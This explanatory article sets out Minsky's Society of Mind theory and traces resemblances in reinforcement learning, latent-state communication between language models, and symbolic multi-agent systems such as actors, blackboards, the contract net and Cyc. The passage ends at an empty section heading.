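# Minsky's Society of Mind and its use in multi-agent systems and reinforcement learning

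## What Minsky proposed and the terms needed to follow it

The society of mind is a theory of intelligence by Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), an American mathematician and computer scientist who co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) argued that a mind consists of many small, mindless processes, and that intelligence appears when they connect in the right ways. He called these processes agents. Because the word now has other meanings in computing, some nearly opposite to his, "Minsky agent" is a clearer name for such a process.

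Minsky wrote the book for general readers as 270 short essays. Much of its early material came from his work with Seymour Papert, a mathematician who joined MIT in 1963 after five years in Geneva with the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget.

### The block-copying robot

The theory came out of an engineering problem. In the late 1960s, Minsky, Papert and their students built a robot from a television camera, a mechanical hand and a computer. Its task was to look at a structure of children's building blocks and build a copy (Singh, 2003). Push Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* is a detailed history, sympathetic to the theory, that he wrote as a doctoral candidate at MIT while working with Minsky.

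Even seeing the blocks was a problem. One approach was to find an object's edges and piece them together. Minsky (1996), in *Smart Machines*, recalled that this fell short because some edges were hidden, some had too little contrast to detect, and some lines were only decoration on a surface. Another researcher might instead look for surfaces by their texture and shading, but this also worked only some of the time.

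So the group added more programs, many of which the book describes in a section called *Easy Things Are Hard*. Where the camera was unreliable, some programs used touch sensors in the fingertips to check that the blocks were where they appeared to be. Others used the camera to detect obstacles while moving the hand. Some programs made plans, and others compared the result with the plan at every step and corrected mistakes. The robot also needed knowledge about which objects it was likely to encounter, because it could rarely make out a shape from the image alone.

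Some of the robot's difficulties had little to do with cameras or hands. Its programs had to prevent it from taking a block from the bottom of a tower to add to the top, which a person would not do. The general principle that an object already serving one goal is not available for the next is easier to state than to apply.

Minsky concluded that no single method would ever be good enough and that several had to work together. This went against the programming habits of the time, which he summed up as choosing one good method and removing its bugs until none remained. It also went against the view of Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence, who wrote in a 1962 memorandum quoted by Singh: "The problem solver should be a single personality, wandering over a goal net". A goal net is the web of goals and subgoals that a task breaks into. In Newell's view, one process moves through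 that web and keeps a single context throughout. Minsky and Papert found that everyday seeing and grasping created too many subtasks for such a process to handle. Newell kept the unified view and later developed Soar, a single architecture meant to cover all of cognition. Minsky still borrowed freely from Newell, including the idea of solving a problem by reducing the differences between the present state and the goal. Singh reads him as filling the mind with such difference-reducers at every level.

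The robot is weak evidence about minds. It showed that particular hand-written vision methods failed when used alone and that a mixture did better, but Minsky conceded in 1996 that neither the robot nor any of its descendants had ever been really reliable. His main argument that human thought also depends on a mixture of methods was biological. Evolution adds new parts to correct the faults of old ones and can seldom redesign them. The index of any large neuroscience textbook lists hundreds of brain parts with different jobs, which would be odd if a few principles explained all of human thought.

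### Builder, agents and agencies

Minsky explains the theory through a child who stacks blocks. He imagines an agent called Builder, which switches on three others. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts a block on it, and End decides whether the tower is high enough. Add switches on Find, Get and Put. Find depends on See to locate a free block. Get uses Move to bring the hand to the block and Grasp to close the fingers on it, and Put uses Move again and then Release. Minsky continues the breakdown until he reaches agents that drive individual muscles. Builder does no building itself, and in the section *Hierarchies* Minsky likens it to a senior executive, far removed from the people who make the product.

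Minsky argues that the knowledge of how to build a tower lies in the connections between agents, that is, in which agents work for which. No single part has this knowledge, and anyone who looked inside Builder would find only a few switches. A list of the names Find, Get and Put would not let anyone predict a tower, because it leaves out these connections. He makes the same point with a box that holds a mouse. No single board can contain the mouse, because each one blocks movement in only one direction, but six boards in the right arrangement block movement in every direction.

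His strictest rule is therefore that whenever an agent has to do something complicated, the theorist must replace it with a group of agents that do simpler things. Without that rule, the theory would explain intelligence by hiding some of it in a part, just as the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine had a human player hidden inside.

The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an agent as any part of the mind that is "simple enough to understand" by itself, even if the behaviour of a group of agents is puzzling. An agency is any group of parts considered in terms of what it accomplishes as a unit, regardless of what each part does. The same thing can be both, as Builder is. By itself, Builder is an agent that turns other agents on and off and contains no knowledge of towers. Together with everything it sets going, Builder is an agency, and an onlooker who saw only the results would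 think it knew how to build. Minsky compares this to a car's steering wheel. To a driver, the wheel is an agency that changes the car's direction. When the steering fails, it is more useful to regard the wheel as one agent among several, a part that turns a shaft that turns a gear.

Minsky changed how he used the terms "agent" and "agency". In 1986 he reserved "agency" for the view from outside. In a 1991 reply to reviewers, which Singh quotes, he used "agent" for the single process as seen from outside and "agency" for the structure inside that produces the behaviour. Both texts describe the same two viewpoints, so the change matters little. Both also make the same distinction of level. A Minsky agent is a mental process simple enough to understand, with no intelligence of its own, and an agency is a group of Minsky agents that together do something none of them can do alone.

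### Diversity and organisation

Singh closes his article with Minsky's statement of the central claim, that intelligence gets its power from the "vast diversity" of the mind's parts and not from any one perfect principle. The lesson of Builder is a separate claim about organisation, that mindless parts can produce intelligence if they connect in suitable ways. Most people who believe that brains produce minds accept some version of the organisation claim. The diversity claim is more contentious, because it requires the parts to differ in their methods, purposes and ways of representing the world, on the grounds that every method fails somewhere. A large network of identical units, all adjusted by one learning rule, would fit the organisation claim but, on its face, count against the diversity claim.

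It is not entirely clear how much the agents differ from one another. Singh describes them as having nothing uniform about them, with each free to use its own type of process. But in *ONR Final Report 1988*, Minsky (1988) told the US Office of Naval Research, which had funded the work, that the theory suited parallel computers because its many simple agents "all use similar processes". There he stressed the differences between agencies, each with its own internal language and representations. The two accounts are consistent if the simplest agents are fairly alike and the specialisation appears in the agencies they form.

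Minsky knew that a theory with so many parts would look untidy beside physics. But he held that the brain works by hundreds of principles, perhaps thousands, and accused psychologists of "physics envy" for seeking a handful of powerful laws. A theory like his is hard to test because it can survive the failure of any one principle. He also didn't explain in detail how to build such a system. In 2003, seventeen years after the book was published, Singh reported few attempts to implement much of it, which he attributed partly to Minsky scattering the mechanisms in fragments throughout the text.

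The word "society" can also mislead, as Singh warns, because human communities consist of general-purpose individuals, whereas Minsky's agents are specialized. A bricklayer can learn to keep the accounts, but Grasp can never learn to do the work of See. What is true of committees or firms therefore may not hold for a society of Minsky agents.

### From the 1970s to *The Emotion Machine*

The theory began in discussions between Minsky and Papert in the early 1970s and took about fifteen years to become a book. In 1974 Minsky published a memo on frames, which are data structures that hold what is typically true of a thing or situation. Singh treats frames with attached procedures as the ancestor of the agent. By October 1976 Minsky and Papert had a substantial draft of a joint book, which already described the mind as a community of agents with limited powers, each able to communicate only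 with certain others. The draft also described "sub-persons" who take part in a person's inner conversations. This is hard to reconcile with the glossary of the 1986 book, where Minsky dismisses the idea of a little person inside the head as unproductive and paradoxical.

Minsky and Papert judged the ideas immature and abandoned the draft without publishing it. Papert turned to education. Minsky continued alone and published parts of the theory in papers, including a 1980 article on K-lines, which are agents that reactivate a remembered set of other agents. He published *The Society of Mind* in 1986.

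Twenty years later, Minsky (2006) returned to the subject in *The Emotion Machine*, with more attention to feelings and common sense. In *Falling in Love*, a draft of that book's first chapter, Minsky (2005) called the parts of a mind "resources" rather than "agents", and admitted to using the new word "in a hazy way" for all sorts of structures and processes. On this account, an emotional state such as anger results when the brain turns one set of resources on and another off. The switching is recognisably the same as in 1986, but a resource can be much larger than an agent, and the draft does not require each one to be simple.

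### Terms from reinforcement learning

Many later attempts to build something like Minsky's society use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system uses a numerical reward to learn, by trial and error, which actions to choose. Minsky did early work in this field as a graduate student, when he designed SNARC, a machine that simulated a rat learning its way through a maze. The standard terms, however, come from the mathematics of sequential decisions, not from *The Society of Mind*.

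Suppose a robot has to learn to stack three blocks. The *state* is the situation it must act in, such as two blocks stacked and the hand empty. An *action* is something it can do in that state, such as grasping the free block. The *reward* is a number it receives after each action, say 10 when the third block comes to rest on the tower and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

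Rewards that come later usually count for less. *Discounting* multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it arrives one step later and 8.1 if it arrives two steps later. The total that the learner tries to make large is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. A learner with accurate Q-values needs no plan, because it can simply take the action with the highest value. At the start its values are guesses. In Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the learner corrects one guess after every step:

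new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that the action led to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available in s′. The expression in square brackets is the error, which is the difference between the new estimate based on this step and the learner's previous estimate. The learning rate α (alpha) is the fraction of that error that each update corrects.

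For example, the robot might have two blocks stacked, an empty hand and a current estimate of 4 for grasping the free block. It grasps the block, receives no reward, and reaches a state where the best action, placing the block, has an estimated value of 8. The reward plus the discounted estimate for placing is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the error is 7.2 − 4 = 3.2. With α = 0.5, the new estimate for grasping is 4 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 5.6. The estimate rises even though grasping earned no reward, because it led to a state with a high estimated value. If placing the block always succeeds and ends the task, its true value is 10, and repeated updates will move the estimate for grasping towards 9.

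In his 1988 report, Minsky objected that once a system has added several quantities together, it is impossible to tell from the sum what each one contributed, so other parts of the system can use the result but cannot examine the reasons for it. He was writing about neural networks with weighted connections, but the same objection applies to Q-values. The robot's Q-value of 5.6 doesn't indicate whether the difficulty is in the grip or in the balance of the tower.

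### Minsky agents and language-model agents

A *multi-agent system* is a system in which two or more agents interact, each making its own decisions. An agent in this sense may be a robot, a trading program or a reinforcement learner with its own policy. What one agent achieves depends on what the others do, and if they are all learning, each agent's environment keeps changing. Engineers also divide a single controller into components, called *modules*, with separate tasks or rewards. A module is often closer to Minsky's idea than an independent agent is, since the modules of one robot have to share one body. The shared word "agent" is not evidence that this work descends from Minsky's. The link is documented where researchers cite or credit him, and any other similarity is only a resemblance.

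A *language-model agent* is a large language model (a neural network that produces text) that acts in steps, using tools and messages. Ordinary software passes the model an instruction, and the model's output may include a request to use a tool, for example to search the web or run a program. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the task is finished or it reaches a limit.

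A language-model agent differs from a Minsky agent in both size and generality. Singh puts a Minsky agent on the scale of a simple subroutine or data structure, while a large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can follow its workings in the way Minsky's definition of an agent requires. Minsky's agent Grasp closes a hand, while one language model can draft a contract, correct a program and explain how to stack blocks. Under Minsky's rule, a language model could not serve as an agent, because it does complicated things and a theorist would have to break it down into simpler parts. A team of language-model agents is closer to the human community that Singh warned readers not to imagine. Such a team's success would be evidence about dividing work among capable agents, but would leave open whether mindless parts can add up to a mind.

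Language-model agents also differ from Minsky's in that they can send one another ordinary sentences and make some sense of a message on almost any subject. In the section *Communication Among Agents*, Minsky points out that an agency as small as Get is too specialised to interpret a complicated request, which raises the question of how it fetches an apple and not a block. He and Papert had disagreed with their own students about this in the 1970s. One of those students, Carl Hewitt, developed a model of computation in which "actors" solve problems by exchanging messages. Singh reports that Minsky and Papert thought agents would be too simple to understand the languages of most other agents, and that most messages would be too complicated to pass around. In this respect, a team of language-model agents is more like Hewitt's actors than Minsky's society.

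## How agents remember and communicate without a shared language

Minsky uses his theory of memory to explain how Get can fetch an apple without receiving instructions about apples. A signal between agents can be very simple if the receiving agency already has a stored response to it. The book's main mechanism for storing these responses is the K-line, short for "knowledge-line".

### What a K-line stores

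In section *8.1 K-Lines*, Minsky describes a K-line as a wirelike structure that attaches itself to whichever agents are active when a person solves a problem or has a good idea. He illustrates this with an analogy he credits to his student Kenneth Haase. If you smear your hands with red paint before you repair a bicycle, every tool you use will end up with red marks. The next time, you can take out the red-marked tools before you start. If you use a different colour for each kind of job, one tool may end up with several colours, just as one agent can belong to many K-lines.

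In section *8.2 Re-membering*, Minsky describes how a K-line forms and is later used. When a person solves a problem, P, a learning process connects the agents active at the time to a new agent, kP, which is the K-line. Later the person faces a different problem, Q, which has already activated other agents. Some part of the mind detects a similarity between Q and P and activates kP, which turns the P-agents back on. The Q-agents remain active, and if all goes well the two sets solve the new problem together.

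The K-line consists only of connections and contains no description of P or its solution. The knowledge stays in the agents that used it. In *K-Lines*, an early memo on the theory, Minsky (1979) wrote that activating a K-line brings about a partial mental state "resembling the one that created it". The resemblance is only rough, partly because the state is partial. In section *8.4 Partial Mental States*, Minsky defines a total state as a list of which agents are active and which are quiet, while a partial state specifies only that certain agents are active. A K-line therefore turns agents on without stopping other activity.

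Some of the old agents will then compete with the present ones for the same agency, as the agents for "round" and "square" do when someone tries to imagine a round square. Minsky argues against giving the old agents priority, although this would restore the past most fully, because a strong enough memory would wipe out the work already done on Q, and the person needs only hints from the past. Other policies would favour the present agents or suppress both sets.

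In section *8.5 Level-Bands*, Minsky also proposes that a K-line attaches firmly to agents at one level of detail and weakly to those above and below it. Someone who has mostly seen red, diamond-shaped kites will assume that Jack's kite is red too. They easily drop this assumption on hearing that the kite is green, because the strongly aroused agents for green suppress the weakly aroused agents for red.

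More detail is lost when a new K-line connects to older K-lines. Someone who watched Jack fly his kite could store the scene by linking one new K-line to those for Jack, Fly and Kite instead of to thousands of separate agents. Minsky admits in section *8.8 Societies of Memories* that such a memory keeps only what the person recognised at the time. He considers the loss worthwhile because the exact scene will never recur and a less exact memory is easier to adapt.

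### Replaying old solutions

A K-line restores a set of agents but not the order in which they acted. Minsky accounts for the order in section *21.7 Generalizing with Pronomes*. A person's first few attempts at a new task are experiments to find which agents to activate, when, and for how long. The person can then store the successful activations as a script and replay it.

In the 1980s the computer scientist Jaime Carbonell developed a related method for problem-solving programs, called derivational analogy. The program stores its whole search, including the reason for each decision and the alternatives that failed, while a simpler program would store only the finished solution and edit it to fit the next problem. On a new problem, Carbonell's program repeats the old decisions one at a time and checks whether each reason still holds. Suppose a robot once moved a red block because it was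 sitting on a blue block that the robot needed. If nothing is on the blue block this time, the program skips that step, whereas a robot following a copy of the old plan would try to lift a block that isn't there.

Push Singh describes K-lines in similar terms, as memories of false starts and unexpected discoveries as well as of the solution. But the K-line of section 8.2 doesn't record reasons that a program could check, and the similarity doesn't show that Carbonell took his method from Minsky. Minsky was wary of storing failures. He wrote that if you tried a wrench and it did not fit, it would be a mistake to paint it red, which would mark it as useful for the job, and that K-lines would need cleverer policies about what to attach. A K-line could keep a failure as a warning without making this mistake, but not if it switched the failed method back on.

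Language-model agents usually keep their memories as text or code. Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play Minecraft, saves each program that works and retrieves it for similar tasks. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate design in which one component attempts tasks using a "playbook", another assesses its successes and shortcomings, and a third summarises the lessons for the next version. The paper cites Minsky's book as an example of psychology and AI influencing each other, but not as the source of the playbook, which only resembles a K-line. A playbook describes what to do and needs a language model to interpret it, whereas a K-line only activates agents, which is all that agents as simple as Minsky's could use.

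### Why small agents cannot share symbols

In section *6.12 Internal Communication*, Minsky argues that the smaller two languages are, the harder it is to translate between them. A word in English or French has many meanings, and a translator's main problem is to narrow them down to one that both languages share. The languages of very small agents have too few meanings for this to work. For example, if one agent can register only whether a hand is open or closed, and another only whether a patch is red, they have no meaning in common.

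Minsky thinks people avoid this problem because they share so much experience. A speaker's words indicate which existing structures in the listener's mind the listener should connect; they do not transmit the thought itself.

The argument applies to agents that develop separately, so it does not rule out a convention imposed from outside. An engineer can wire a thermostat and a boiler to share an on/off signal, for example. Minsky's agent Add switches on the agent Get in the same way, so Get has nothing to interpret. In the late 1980s, designers of multi-agent systems took up shared conventions on a larger scale with KQML, a standard message language. In an example from the computer scientist Munindar Singh (1998), one agent uses KQML to tell another that it is raining.

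Minsky wanted agents to communicate without a shared language. *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (Minsky, 1977) had already discussed how agents' simplicity affects their communication. In a passage from the same period, which Push Singh quotes, Minsky said he hoped to bypass "the need for dispersed but consistent symbol definitions".

### Polynemes and paranomes

One of his alternatives is the polyneme, an agent that sends the same signal to several agencies, each of which has learned its own response. In section *19.5 Polynemes*, the polyneme for "apple" puts the colour agency into its state for red, the shape agency into its state for round, and the size agency into its state for apple-sized. The signal activates a K-line in the colour agency, and that K-line restores one of the agency's earlier states. The signal itself carries no information about redness or roundness.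 No agency needs another's code, but each must learn a separate response to every polyneme that reaches it.

A polyneme also lets an agent fetch an apple without sending a message about apples. *A K-Line-Based Language for Artificial Intelligence Programming* (Hearn, 2002), a doctoral proposal at MIT, works out the details. Robert Hearn set out to implement the ideas in Minsky's book, and Minsky was one of his thesis readers. In Hearn's scheme, an agent that needs an apple first puts the visual agency into the state it has when it perceives one, and then activates a grasping agent. The visual agency then tends to pick out any apple in the scene, and the hand closes on whatever it picks out, so no agent has to tell the grasping agent what to grasp.

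Hearn also found that other agents can interrupt the visual agency's own work. If it is tracking a glass of water when another agent switches it to "apple", any behaviour that depends on the glass may go wrong. Preventing this requires temporary memory, for which he found no detailed mechanism in Minsky's book. He therefore gave each temporary memory its own copy of the agency's units, so that the copy could hold "apple" while the agency went on tracking the glass. He had used such copies in an earlier project with simulated creatures, whose behaviour he called fairly rudimentary. That project shows the scheme can work on a small scale, but it is little evidence that the scheme would work in a society of thousands of agents.

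Paranomes further reduce the need for signals. They build on pronomes, which are agents tied to a role, such as the origin of a movement, with a short-term memory for whatever currently fills it. A paranome operates on matching roles in several kinds of representation at once. Minsky's example in section *29.3 Paranomes* is "Mary gives Jack the kite". The origin is Mary's hand when the event is represented as the kite moving through space, and Mary's property when it is represented as ownership moving. The paranome for "origin" sets both, so the agencies for space and property can each apply their own methods to the same event.

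Singh gives the example of an object's location, which one agency might represent relative to the body and another relative to the room. When one representation changes, the paranome changes the other to match. He suggests this may be the most common form of communication in Minsky's theory, because an agency often already has the information it needs.

The agencies communicate without a common code, but some signal still has to travel along the connections between them, and those connections have to be right. In the *Glossary and Bibliography*, Minsky attributes the effects of paranomes and similar agents more to genetic architecture than to learning. Evolution would then have to produce the connections that translate between agencies, and he does not explain in detail how it would do so.

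### Random codes on shared wires

If every polyneme had its own wire to every agency, a brain would need an enormous number of wires. In section *20.8 Connection Lines*, Minsky reduces that number by borrowing a scheme that Calvin Mooers invented in 1946, in which all the agents share one bundle of wires. Each sender switches on a fixed set of wires, chosen at random, and each receiver responds only when every wire in a particular set is on.

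Suppose the bundle has 100 wires and each symbol uses 10 of them. This gives about 17 trillion possible codes, compared with only 100 if each symbol had its own wire. A receiver never misses a symbol that is present, because all 10 of that symbol's wires are on. But it can falsely detect an absent symbol if other symbols happen to switch on all 10 of the absent symbol's wires.

If five symbols are active at once, the chance that none of them uses a given wire is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. About 41% of the wires are therefore on. The chance that all 10 wires of an absent symbol are among them is roughly 0.41¹⁰, or 1.3 in 10,000. The risk rises steeply as the bundle fills up:

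| Symbols active at once | Wires on | Chance that an absent symbol appears present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 5 | 41% | 1.3 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.4 in 100 |
| 20 | 88% | 27 in 100 |

False alarms also become more common as the vocabulary grows. With five symbols active, a false alarm will occur somewhere about one time in eight if 1,000 symbols are in use, and there will be about 13 at every moment if 100,000 are in use. More wires solve the problem. Minsky's example has 10,000 wires, with about 50 per sender and 100 senders active at once, and he puts the chance of wrongly arousing any particular receiver at less than one in a trillion.

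Wires in this scheme start without meanings. Minsky suggests that receivers could learn which patterns to respond to by adjusting the weight they give to each wire, as simple learning machines do. But in section *20.9 Distributed Memory* he calls keeping the wiring purely random "a bad idea", because a sender would find it very hard to learn how to exploit a receiver's abilities if no wire meant anything by itself. He expects small groups of wires to acquire local meanings.

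### Messages that learners invent

In 2016, thirty years after the book, Jakob Foerster and colleagues showed that signals with no initial meaning can acquire one through use in multi-agent reinforcement learning. They gave their learners a version of an old riddle in which prisoners enter a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate only by leaving a light switch on or off. The prisoners all win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited the room, and lose if the announcement is premature.

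In one version of the experiment, each learner estimated Q-values for its possible messages as it did for its other actions. In the other, learners sent graded signals during training, and the receiver's error passed back through the channel to adjust the sender. At test time the signals were again either on or off. The second method learned faster because the sender received direct information about how its message should have differed. In the same year, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained agents that received the average of one another's internal states instead of symbols.

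These results support Minsky's idea that agents can learn the meaning of a signal without a prior convention, but they are weaker evidence about his small, dissimilar agents. Foerster's learners shared a goal and could use copies of the same network, which gave them much of the common ground that See and Grasp lack. The connection with Minsky is again a resemblance. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) traces the history of models that exchange internal states back to this 2016 work.

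### Language models that exchange internal states

Language models share a rich language, which is consistent with Minsky's view because the models are large. In section *21.4 Communication Among Agents*, he allowed that the mind's largest agencies might be able to handle sentences. The models' internal workings offer a more interesting comparison.

When one language-model agent sends text to another, the receiving model has to compute its own internal state from the words. Some newer systems pass on the sender's state directly, often as its key-value cache. This working memory holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each word or word fragment at each layer of the model. To produce the next word, the model weights each value by how closely its key matches the model's current state. In LatentMAS, the agents are copies of one model, and the sender's cache is placed in front of the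 receiver's at each layer. The receiver continues as if it had processed the sender's material itself.

The LatentMAS paper reports an average gain of 2.8% over a text version on nine benchmarks and credits it to the "latent thoughts" in the cache. Cheng and colleagues tested that explanation by giving the receiver the wrong cache. In their first experiment, the sender's prompt contained four made-up facts linking nonsense words, and the receiver's contained only a four-option multiple-choice question about those facts. With the right cache, one 8-billion-parameter model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from irrelevant facts, it scored 23–25%, about what guessing would give. With a cache from a different question, it scored about 11%, because most of its answers were the correct ones for that other question. These results show that the cache carried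 specific information and that the receiver used it.

On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone, the specific content of the sender's cache made almost no difference. On school mathematics and science questions, accuracy with the right cache and with a mismatched one was equivalent to within 2.8 points. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while replacing it with the cache from another question lowered it by 0.4. The receiver gained from having a well-formed cache before its own, almost regardless of which problem it came from. A higher benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that one model has passed information about the problem to another.

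How the receiver takes in the foreign state also matters. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave one copy of a small model a passage containing a fact and a second copy, the receiver, the same passage with the fact blanked out. The receiver answered 18% of questions correctly without help and 66.5% with the full passage. Replacing its keys with close substitutes, taken from other passages the same model had processed, reduced accuracy to zero. When the receiver kept its own cache and could also draw on the sender's, accuracy rose well above 18%, and after a little training it matched the result from the full passage. This resembles Minsky's advice that a K-line should add to the present state and not overwhelm it. The parallel is limited because the sender's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, worked best when they replaced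 the receiver's own, provided the experimenters supplied the right position and layer.

Sharing between different families of models failed in every configuration tested. Two models may both produce fluent English and still have incompatible internal codes, which fits Minsky's picture of agencies that cannot read one another's states. But he attributed the barrier to agencies having too few meanings, which doesn't explain the failure in these models. A common origin seems to matter more than size. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) states as a general rule that copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models usually need a learned translation.

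Such translations are improving. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained a small adapter that sends a summary of the information the receiver does not already have. In early experiments with models that had different contexts, the adapter raised the share of exactly correct answers by 23% and ran 8.5 times faster than communication by text.

### What text loses and what it adds

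Text leaves out whatever the sender computed but did not put into words. Minsky describes the human equivalent in section 8.3, *Mental States and Dispositions*, where a novice can remember how it felt to be at a concert but cannot describe the music in detail. A K-line can reactivate a widespread mental state all at once, but a description has to compress that state into a few words.

It is not yet clear how much this loss matters for language models. In the experiment with nonsense words, the 8-billion-parameter model also answered every question correctly when the facts were written into its prompt. Cheng and colleagues meant this as a check on the task, not a comparison of text with caches, but it does mean that words could convey the information fully. A harder test would involve information that the sender can use but struggles to describe. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study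 by Wenzel, also from 2026, in which the internal channel performed as well as text but never better.

Text has the advantage that any model can use it, including one from another developer, and people can read it too. Minsky observed that a word has a predictable effect on others only under "strict, public discipline" about its use, which private signals inside a mind do not need. That discipline lets a person read what one agent sent another and object to it. The words may leave out much of the sender's computation, but if text is the only channel, they are a complete record of what the receiver got. A cache leaves no such transcript, and someone could alter it on the way without any visible sign. *KVMARK* (2026) uses a hidden watermark to help detect such changes, but the watermark does not make the cache readable to people.

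## How symbolic AI and early multi-agent systems used the idea

Minsky wanted agents to work together without a common language. But most AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s that divided work among specialised parts gave those parts a common language, or at least a shared place to write their results. Some of this research came from Minsky's laboratory and has a documented link to his theory, but much of it only resembles the theory.

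### Frames and actors

A frame has slots for the parts or properties of whatever it describes, and a slot can hold a default value until the program has better information. A frame for an office might have slots for a desk, a computer and a whiteboard, so a program that recognises an office can assume there is a desk before detecting one. A slot can also have an attached procedure, a small program that runs when the slot needs a value or receives one. In GUS, a program that Daniel Bobrow and colleagues built in 1977 to arrange air trips by typed conversation, an empty slot for the travel date triggered a procedure that asked the customer for it.

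Minsky argued in his 1974 memo that theories of thinking should use larger pieces of knowledge than they usually did and tie facts more closely to the procedures that use them. The memo included an essay by his student Scott Fahlman, who pictured a frame as a packet of facts and agencies that could contain other frames. When a frame became active, everything inside it became available unless something cancelled it, and any number of frames could be active at once. Singh reports that Minsky later called the essay one of the clearest images of how societies of mind might work. Minsky also admitted to changing a few of its terms, so the word "agencies" may be his rather than Fahlman's. Frames and the society of mind are directly linked, because Minsky developed one from the other.

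Carl Hewitt developed actors at the same laboratory. An actor is a small program with its own address and private data. When a message arrives, the actor can send messages to other actors, create new ones and change how it will treat the next message. No actor can alter another's data directly. Suppose two programs each try to withdraw $80 from an account that holds $100. If the account is an actor, it handles one message at a time, so it pays the first request and refuses the second without any supervising program. Hewitt reported in 1976 that passing messages this way let his group avoid the complicated control machinery of Conniver, an earlier language in which one procedure could change another's internal variables.

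The documented link between Hewitt and Minsky is that they were colleagues working on similar problems at the same time. Hewitt published his actor model about ten years before *The Society of Mind*. Unlike a Minsky agent, an actor can be as complicated as its programmer likes.

### Blackboards and contracts

An actor needs the address of every actor it sends messages to. A blackboard system avoids this by giving all its specialised programs, called knowledge sources, a shared store. Each knowledge source checks the store for entries it can use and adds its own results.

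The best-known example is Hearsay-II, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University completed in 1976. It interpreted spoken requests about a collection of computer science abstracts. Its blackboard had separate levels for sound segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. One knowledge source divided the signal into segments, and others proposed and rated syllables that fitted the segments and words that fitted the syllables. Another joined neighbouring words into phrases and predicted which words could come next, and the system then checked those predictions against the sound. Hearsay-II could therefore use evidence from grammar to correct an early mistake about a syllable. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, it interpreted about 90% of its test sentences correctly.

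Blackboard systems are difficult to control because each new entry may give several knowledge sources something to do, and the system has to choose which to run first. Hearsay-II used a scheduler to rank the pending jobs, which was manageable with about a dozen knowledge sources. If 12 sources could each respond to 100 entries, the scheduler would have at most 1,200 jobs to rank. With 1,000 sources and 10,000 entries, it could have 10 million. Ranking jobs well also requires knowing which methods suit which problems, and a blackboard doesn't supply that knowledge.

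Singh wrote in 2003 that nobody had built a blackboard system with even hundreds of agents. He said this was because most agents cannot interpret one another's representations, and those that can often conflict. He thought a larger system would need more "managerial" expertise, meaning knowledge about problem-solving itself. Minsky and Papert had these same problems in mind in the 1970s, but the blackboard only parallels their work and did not come from it. Newell used the image of workers gathered around a blackboard in 1962, in the same memorandum that called for a problem solver with a single personality.

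Reid Smith's contract net, published in 1980, assigns tasks through bidding, without a central scheduler. Smith's test case was a network of sensor stations that track vehicles. A station that needs help broadcasts an announcement describing the task and listing the equipment required, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Idle stations with the right equipment reply with bids that give details such as their position. The first station, acting as manager, awards the contract to the best bidder, which does the work and reports the result. The winner can split the task and announce the pieces, so a station may be a contractor for one job and a manager for another.

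Smith took the idea from business contracts, so it too resembles Minsky's theory without coming from it. It also requires more of each agent than Minsky's theory allows. A bidder must understand the announcement and judge how well it could do the job, and an agent like Grasp can do neither.

### Layered robots and Cyc

In 1986 Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, published a robot design with no central store or model of the world. The lowest layer of the robot's control system kept it from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Each layer was a network of finite state machines, simple devices with a few internal states, that exchanged short numerical messages over fixed wires. All the layers ran at once, and a higher layer could override signals in a lower one. Brooks could test the obstacle-avoiding layer on a real robot and then leave it unchanged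 while he added the next.

Brooks's Behavior Language of 1990 made such networks easier to write. It looked like Lisp, the usual language of AI research, but it translated programs into finite state machines that the robot ran directly. Singh calls it an attempt at something like a programming language for societies of mind, though he doesn't report that Brooks took the design from Minsky.

Brooks's machines are closer in size to Minsky's agents than actors or knowledge sources are, but the two men disagreed about representation. Brooks wanted to do without internal descriptions of the world, while Minsky's theory relied on frames and K-lines. Hearn, in *Putting Minsky and Brooks Together*, thought people exaggerated the opposition. He pointed out that the word "symbol" does not appear in the index of *The Society of Mind* and that both men were aiming for human-level AI.

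Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, and by 2003 it contained over a million facts and rules. A collection that large will contain contradictions, such as "Dracula is a vampire" and "there are no vampires." Cyc handles this by dividing its knowledge into microtheories, each with its own assumptions, so that one can describe the novel and another the real world. Each microtheory must be internally consistent, but two microtheories may contradict each other. "Lifting rules" translate statements from one microtheory to another.

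Singh compares microtheories to Minsky's agencies, but he traces them to John McCarthy's work on contexts, so this is another parallel. He adds that Cyc contained much knowledge about the outside world and far less about how to learn, reason or reflect. In *Building Grounded Abstractions for Artificial Intelligence Programming*, Hearn (2001) thought it unlikely that the representations in such databases would be the ones an intelligent machine needs, and he expected that a machine would have to learn most of its knowledge at least once.

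### Programs built on the theory

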